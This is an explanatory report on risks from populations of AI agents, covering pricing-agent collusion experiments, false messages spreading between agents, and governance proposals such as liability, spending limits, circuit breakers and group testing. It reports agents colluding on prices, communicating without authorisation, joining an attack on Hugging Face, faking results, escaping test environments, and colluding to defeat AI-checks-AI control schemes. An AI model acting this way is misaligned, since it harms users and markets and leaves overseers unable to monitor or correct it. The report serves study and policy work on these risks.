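Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, objected that real sellers differ more than these agents did. They varied one difference at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1:

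| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents aiming for long-term profit | 22% |
| One aiming for long-term profit, one for immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three agents aiming for long-term profit | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Differences in the sellers' goals and data made high prices harder to maintain, because one seller had more incentive to cut its price or was less able to detect the other's cuts. A difference in model size did not have this effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Instructions to avoid collusion also affected the agents' behaviour, so companies have at least one easy countermeasure.

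Adding enough competitors also lowered prices, but three sellers charged more than two. Markets with many sellers seem safer than the two-firm experiments suggest, but a market with three is not obviously safe.

Buying models from different suppliers may not solve the problem either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested markets of three or more firms whose agents ran on models from different suppliers. Mixing suppliers did not in itself reduce collusion, and a single participant could set the price level for everyone. The firm that raised the price was not necessarily the one that profited. The sellers' goals and the information they can see therefore seem to matter more than which company made their models.

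### When a false message keeps spreading

Prices spread through a market because everyone can see them. A false claim or a harmful instruction can also pass from agent to agent, and a simple model called a branching process shows when it will die out. The expected number of agents to which each affected agent passes the message is

R = contacts × chance of transmission per contact

If R is below 1, each step reaches fewer new agents than the one before. Above 1, the number tends to grow.

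| Contacts | Chance per contact | R | Expected new cases at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

When each agent has 20 contacts and a 10% chance of transmission to each, R is 2, and an outbreak still dies out early by luck about 18% of the time. Reducing contacts to eight or the chance of transmission to 4% lowers R to 0.8, at which an outbreak affects five agents on average, including the first.

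The model assumes that every contact is new and that transmissions are independent. The first assumption fails as an outbreak grows, because more contacts have already received the message, so growth slows. The second is more dangerous when agents run on the same AI model. Suppose that out of 25 false messages, 24 convince no agents and one convinces all of them. The average chance of transmission is 4%, so with 20 contacts per agent, R is 0.8, which looks safe. But the one convincing message passes from each agent to all 20 of its contacts.

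Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, reach a similar conclusion in a preliminary mathematical study, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They show that dividing a network into segments and using different models can contain an outbreak, but segments do not protect agents from a fault already in a model they all use. They also warn that blocking technical connections is not enough if agents can still persuade each other in ordinary messages. Their numbers are illustrative, so the study explains how the risks are related but doesn't estimate their size.

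Wang and Saxena calculate from published test results that an outbreak could begin if just ten agents read the same channel, even with the most resistant model tested. This implies a chance of transmission above 10% per reader. On a message board with over a thousand readers, like the one where a false belief spread among OpenAI's agents, a chance of only 0.1% per reader would be enough for an outbreak to begin.

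### From short prompts to deployed agents

All these experiments simplify what a deployed agent can do, and some of the simplifications may understate the danger. Fish and colleagues let their sellers communicate only through prices, but they cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which models had other means of communication and used them to collude. Experiments that ban messages may therefore show less collusion than a real market would.

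Other simplifications probably make failure more likely. A simulated depositor has no deposit insurance, and a simulated trader usually can't ask its owner about a strange headline. A company could also give its agent much longer instructions than these experiments used. A sentence or two changed the prices in Fish and colleagues' test, so a result from one short prompt is not enough to predict the prices a particular company's agent would set.

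Fixed limits outside the model could matter more than any prompt, but designers often leave them out. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven with published code enforced a limit on losses or holdings outside the model. In this respect, at least, the simulated traders resemble the designs that other developers are likely to copy, though commercial products may have better controls.

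Real deployments are already large enough to study. Wang and Saxena report that the broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic use generative AI for pricing. But Keppo and colleagues note that pricing by language models is too recent to have produced much public data. A broker could estimate r from its own records by checking how often separately owned agents make the same trade after the same news. Without such data, researchers can use the experiments to identify dangerous conditions but not to estimate how common those conditions are.

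## 2025 to December 2026: proposals for governing populations of agents

When thousands of agents make the same trade, a broker can't solve the problem by correcting one of them, because each may be doing what its owner asked. Since 2025 researchers have proposed rules for what agents share, such as markets, message channels and models, alongside older work on making each agent safe. Many of these measures don't yet exist in a usable form. Singapore has published a voluntary framework for agents.

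### Why careful agents can do harm together

Developers test AI systems one at a time, even though many of the systems will meet each other in use. Hammond and colleagues argue that such tests miss some of the worst outcomes. Agents can be competent and loyal to their owners and still fight over a resource, or pass on an error that grows at every step. Seven factors make these failures more likely:

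| Factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | one agent knows something that another doesn't | a robot company claims that a job costs it €6 when the true cost is €4 |
| Network effects | a small change in the links between agents changes how the whole group behaves | a false message dies out when agents have 8 contacts but spreads when they have 20 |
| Selection pressures | training or competition favours harmful behaviour | firms keep the pricing agent that earns most, even if it earns more by colluding |
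| Destabilising dynamics | agents react to each other in a loop | a program sells more as trading volume rises, and its sales raise the volume |
| Commitment and trust | agents can't make promises that others believe | depositors withdraw because they expect others to withdraw |
| Emergent agency | a group has goals or abilities that no member has | several models together carry out an attack that none could carry out alone |
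| Multi-agent security | agents give attackers new ways in | a patrol robot repeats a false report to its teammates |

Emergent agency is especially hard to test for. An attacker can split a cyberattack into steps that each look harmless and give them to different models, all of which may have passed their own safety tests.

Collusion could also undermine plans for controlling advanced AI. Many of these plans have one system check another, which works only if the two have different goals. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well such plans withstand collusion.

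Proposals from this period include testing groups of agents as well as single models, building safer infrastructure for agents, and learning from fields like finance that already regulate many interacting programs. Companies will probably build the infrastructure that earns them money, such as protocols that make agents more useful. Governments may have to support tools for reporting incidents, which earn little.

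In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that most of these risks had not yet appeared, which made much of their case a forecast. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026 is the clearest evidence since then that a group of agents can do things nobody tested for.

### How open the agents' economy should be

One way to protect people from failures among agents is to limit how far those failures can spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies economies of agents by whether they arise by design or by accident, and by whether their boundary with the human economy is open or closed. A laboratory market in which agents trade play money is planned and closed, while agents that book hotels with their owners' credit cards are part of an open economy that nobody planned.

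One reason to plan the boundary is that agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react, so people often can't intervene during a crisis. If the boundary is open, a crash among agents affects everyone else too, much as automated trading in May 2010 affected ordinary shareholders. The boundary will be open unless there is a deliberate decision about it, because every company that connects its agents to shops and banks opens it further. No company can close it alone, since its competitors would keep trading.

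An agent economy completely closed off from the human one would be useless, because people need to receive the goods that agents buy, such as the dentist's lamp. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider partial barriers, including a currency that only agents use. Suppose each company can convert no more than €10,000 worth of this currency into euros a day without a person's approval. If a faulty agent overpays a supplier by €1 million within a minute, the supplier can take only €10,000 out of the agents' market that day without approval. The limit would also delay companies with legitimate reasons to convert more.

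A separate currency could also make competition fairer. If everybody's agent starts with the same number of credits, a rich owner can't use their wealth to outbid others for a scarce delivery slot. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. More capable agents would still bid better, as Tomašev and colleagues concede, and people without agents could not bid at all.

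The proposal relies mainly on the analogy with fast trading. That analogy supports automatic halts better than it supports a new currency, because in 2010 a five-second pause was enough to stabilise prices even though everyone was trading in ordinary dollars.

### General ability from many specialised agents

A closed boundary matters more if the agents behind it can do more together than anyone expects. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents:

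1. Single models have uneven skills, and can solve a hard scientific problem but fail at an easy one.
2. Specialised agents are cheaper for most tasks, so companies will run many kinds side by side.
3. Protocols like MCP and A2A let an agent find and use the skills it lacks.
4. A network of such agents could therefore cover the full range of human tasks before any single agent does.
5. Developers who test agents individually would not notice.

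"Distributional AGI Safety" gives the example of a financial report. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the revenue figures, a third runs calculations and an orchestrator writes the summary. To detect a patchwork AGI, the paper proposes watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data.

Kim and colleagues' experiments support the argument for financial analysis, where teams did well, but weaken it for sequential tasks, where they did not. A network therefore doesn't automatically have all its members' combined abilities. Single agents have also improved. Part of the evidence for their uneven skills is that most models could not reliably finish software tasks longer than three hours, but newer models have passed that limit. As single agents become more general, a patchwork of agents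 is less likely to reach general intelligence before a single agent does. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, is sceptical of the wider idea and regards the imminent collective superintelligence of agents as a story that the AI industry likes to tell.

Tomašev and colleagues see one advantage in a patchwork, which is that messages and payments between agents are visible from outside, whereas a model's internal processes are hard to inspect. This advantage is limited when the messages are cryptic, as some were on the board at OpenAI. *Distributional AGI Safety* is still useful if no patchwork AGI ever appears, because ordinary groups of agents also need supervision. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) builds on it and describes the underlying problem as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole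 system.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the market, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. They expect the layers to be robust if each fails for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, one in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1⁴). But if half of each layer's misses are actions that every layer misses, one in 20 gets through, 500 times as many. This could happen if the same model writes the market's contracts, tests the agents and reads the logs.

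### Six measures compared

The concrete measures differ in whom they would bind and how much evidence supports them:

| Measure | What it would change | Who could enforce it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering owners and making them liable | victims could find somebody to pay | courts, and businesses that refuse unregistered agents | long experience with companies, little with agents |
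| Limits on rate and spending | one faulty agent could do less damage | the operator, or the service that the agent uses | fixed loss limits prevented a crash among simulated traders |
| Circuit breakers | people would have time to find the cause | whoever runs the market or platform | one worked in May 2010, but a similar rule never started in 300 simulated runs |
| Mixing models | fewer agents would make the same mistake | large buyers and financial regulators | models from different suppliers still share many errors |
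| Testing groups before release | developers could find failures that single tests miss | developers together, or a government laboratory | groups developed biases that their members' first moves did not show |
| Independent investigation | outsiders could learn why an incident happened | the company itself, unless a law requires access | one detailed inquiry, at OpenAI |

Spending limits have the strongest evidence relative to their cost. An operator can introduce them today without anyone else's cooperation, but a limit helps only if it can stop an order, which Knight Capital's could not.

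### Who pays when several agents cause harm

Suppose the robot carrying the dentist's lamp knocks somebody down and causes €30,000 of damage. The dentist's agent required delivery by five, the carrier's agent chose a crowded route, and the robot company's software steered the robot.

Hammond and colleagues see two legal difficulties in assigning liability for harm caused by agents. First, courts often award damages only if someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the owner nor the developer of an agent could have expected what it did, nobody may be liable, and there is little case law on what they ought to expect. Second, if several owners are at fault, the court has to divide the blame. The doctrine of joint and several liability already helps with this by letting the victim claim the full damages from any one of the owners, who must then recover the others' shares.

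Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a model, because a firm can be liable as a whole for what its employees do together. This suits a team of agents with one operator, but it is harder to apply when agents from three unrelated operators cooperate on a single delivery, because there is no firm that could pay.

Holding someone liable for an agent also requires finding its owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose admitting an agent to a market only if its identifier can be traced to a verified person or company, and they would apply the same rule to agents created by other agents. Enforcement should target the owner because an owner can replace a blocked agent with a new one. On Moltbook, for example, people could register as many agents as they liked.

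A register that links every agent to a person would reduce privacy, because it could reveal who has been comparing divorce lawyers or cancer clinics. A registrar could keep the names secret and release them only to a court, so that a carrier learns only that someone has checked the owner, but a leak would still expose everyone on the register at once.

Insurance could provide compensation when blame is unclear, and insurers could charge less for safer agents. But insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing €10,000 of damage. If they fail independently, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, worth €1 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the agents run on one model and fail together once a century, the average annual cost is the same, but claims in the year they fail total €100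 million.

### Fees, limits and halts

Many services, such as free cancellation at restaurants, depend on people having little time. Hammond and colleagues recommend identifying such services before agents overwhelm them. A restaurant could then limit each agent owner to two open reservations, which is another reason to register owners.

A small fee on every interaction would have a similar effect without a fixed limit. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea from proposals to tax rapid financial trading. At a tenth of a cent per message, the dentist's agent could send 50 messages for five cents, while an agent that requested a million price quotes would pay €1,000. But the fee would hardly deter a group with a valuable goal. OpenAI's agents could have sent all 70,000 of their messages and files for about €70.

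Fees can also depend on how much harm an action does. In another example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent that adds a text to a shared database pays more if the text mostly repeats existing entries, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Somebody would have to decide when repetition is useful, such as when a new text independently confirms an earlier one.

If fees and limits don't contain a problem, a circuit breaker can stop it. Tomašev and colleagues propose first slowing the fastest agents or raising their fees, and pausing all non-essential activity only if that fails. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking over most of the computing power. If agents know that 1,000 transactions a minute cause a halt, they can stay at 999, so the thresholds would have to be secret and variable, which would also make planning harder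 for honest owners.

A halt also needs someone with the authority to order it. In *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, Schneier imagines a disaster in 2028 that begins with a minor bug at a major internet provider. Many companies' agents respond by starting servers at other cloud firms, which is a sensible precaution for one company but causes a surge in demand when all of them do it. In May 2010 the contracts traded on one exchange, which could pause trading. In Schneier's scenario the agents belong to many companies, and no single platform could stop them all.

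Stopping can also be dangerous, as it was when robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's ring road. A circuit breaker for robots would have to let each machine finish crossing a junction or put down its load before stopping.

### Testing groups and mixing their models

Good experimental evidence supports testing agents in groups, since Ashery and colleagues found a collective bias that would not have shown up if new agents had been tested one at a time.

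There are too many possible groups of agents to test them all. With ten models on the market, there are 45 pairs of different models, but 92,378 possible mixes for a group of ten agents. Developers would have to choose the mixes most likely to occur. They would also have to share unreleased models with competitors, which Hammond and colleagues expect them to resist for commercial reasons. A government institute could instead run the tests confidentially. Researchers have started to build suitable testing methods, such as *Colosseum* (2026), which audits cooperating agents for collusion.

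Requiring companies to use different models is harder to justify. Mixing suppliers removes only some of the shared errors, and a weaker model chosen for variety may make more mistakes of its own. Hammond and colleagues recommend a more modest first step: documenting which products depend on which models and data. A regulator could then see that six apparently independent brokers all use the same model.

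### Investigators from outside

Tests before release will miss some failures, so METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from more than one major developer deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or escaping from a test environment. Nobody knows how many tasks went well, so this count can't be used to work out how often agents misbehave.

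METR wants investigators to find out what drove an agent's behaviour and whether training rewarded it. They would have to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also train a model without part of the data and check whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take months, so investigators would first do a shorter one and publish the basic facts.

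METR's own inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this standard, particularly because it did not cover training. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security magazine, OpenAI also defined the period under investigation and provided much of the data. The article adds that OpenAI could see its agents' unauthorised communication from May but did not understand its significance until July. An independent inquiry can't shorten that delay if it starts only after the company has noticed a problem.

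The article argues that voluntary commitments risk becoming "performative restraint", because companies keep control of the evidence and the pace of development. This criticism applies less to the July inquiry, which published details embarrassing to OpenAI. But another company could refuse such an inquiry unless there were a legal right of access.

### Supervision: 300 people for 30,000 agents

Many proposals rely on people to approve important actions. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a person check payments and outside messages before they take effect, but warn that this becomes impractical when there are too many of them.

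Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic has reported on one of its platforms, and each asks one question a day. If a person can answer 100 questions in an eight-hour shift, spending just under five minutes on each, the company needs 300 people.

If the questions arrive evenly around the clock, 1,250 come in every hour. A third of the staff is on duty at any time, and these 100 people answer 12.5 questions an hour each, so they can just keep up. Now suppose a shared database fails and every agent asks one extra question at the same moment. If the ordinary questions keep arriving, the time needed to clear the backlog depends on how much spare capacity there is:

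| Total staff | Answers per hour | Time to clear 30,000 extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,250 | never |
| 330 | 1,375 | 10 days |
| 450 | 1,875 | 2 days |
| 7,500 | 31,250 | 1 hour |

In practice, agents may stop asking questions while they wait for an answer, so the queue would eventually clear even with 300 people answering. But the agents' work would stop in the meantime, as it did for Waymo's cars when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

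The staff could also answer faster. But if 100 people had to answer all the questions in an hour, they would have less than 12 seconds for each, and most would probably approve whatever the agent suggested, making human approval a formality.

Software can group identical questions so that one person can answer all 30,000 at once. This removes the backlog, but a wrong answer is then repeated 30,000 times. Trying the answer on a few dozen agents first would be safer. Companies can also give agents a harmless default, such as saving their work and waiting, so that a late answer only delays the work. AI reviewers could take over the easy questions, though a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same errors they do.

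### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026. A press release from the country's digital ministry, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The framework applies to any organisation that uses agents in Singapore, including agents from outside suppliers. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

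The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by Singapore's regulator IMDA, has separate passages on multi-agent systems and on systemic risks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added examples of how companies had dealt with multi-agent systems, other firms' agents and automation bias (trusting a machine's suggestions too readily).

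A voluntary guide is quick to change, and four months between launch and update is fast for a government. But the guide is written for the organisations that use agents. The dentist and the carrier could both follow it carefully while nobody took responsibility for a market in which thousands of such agents interact.

Rules for robots have a similar gap. China's draft standard on lost connections would apply to each automated car separately. US restrictions on new foreign-made humanoids depend on where a robot comes from and don't cover how two companies' robots share a corridor.

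### Whether safe agents and existing law would be enough

A commenter in the online forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* objects that developers should first make single agents safe. The commenter thinks every agent in the attack on Hugging Face put its goal ahead of obeying the law, which would explain the attack without any group effect.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, takes nearly the opposite view. He distinguishes swarms, whose members copy their neighbours, from tribes, whose members build up shared knowledge and rules that outlast any individual. He thinks OpenAI's agents formed a tribe, which would be harder to stop by removing a few members.

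METR's findings partly support each of them. Agents built new message boards after OpenAI erased the old one, and their individual tendencies explain that better than shared knowledge does. But the rush to join the attack after its first success probably depended on news that spread on the board. The commenter is right about the priority, because agents that refused to break into other companies' servers would have prevented the attack. Limits on communication would only have made the attack smaller, but they are useful as long as developers can't guarantee such refusals.

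Existing law works well in some cases. For example, identifying OpenAI as the operator of the agents that attacked Hugging Face does not require a new register. The law is harder to apply to harm that no one intended or could have predicted, and to high prices that two pricing agents reach without any agreement between their owners.

New rules could also favour large firms. Suppose a safety certificate costs €100,000. A company with a million customers pays 10 cents per customer, while a start-up with 1,000 customers pays €100. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore adjust disclosure duties to a company's size. They also want certified agents to be able to charge more, because careful agents are slower and more expensive to run than careless ones and would otherwise lose customers to them. Whoever gained control of central registers and monitors could also disable the safeguards or use them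 against competitors.

These proposals are hardest to apply to people who ignore the rules. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers may have little control over an open-source agent once they have released it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of operators who use groups of agents to manipulate public opinion. Such operators have good reason to hide their identities. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice disrupted a Russia-linked network of 968 false accounts on X.

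Platforms can act against such groups without knowing who owns them. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst propose in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that social networks continuously look for accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be a coincidence, since language models can now write a different text for every account. This method would also flag some human campaigns, because supporters of a cause often post about the same thing at the same time.
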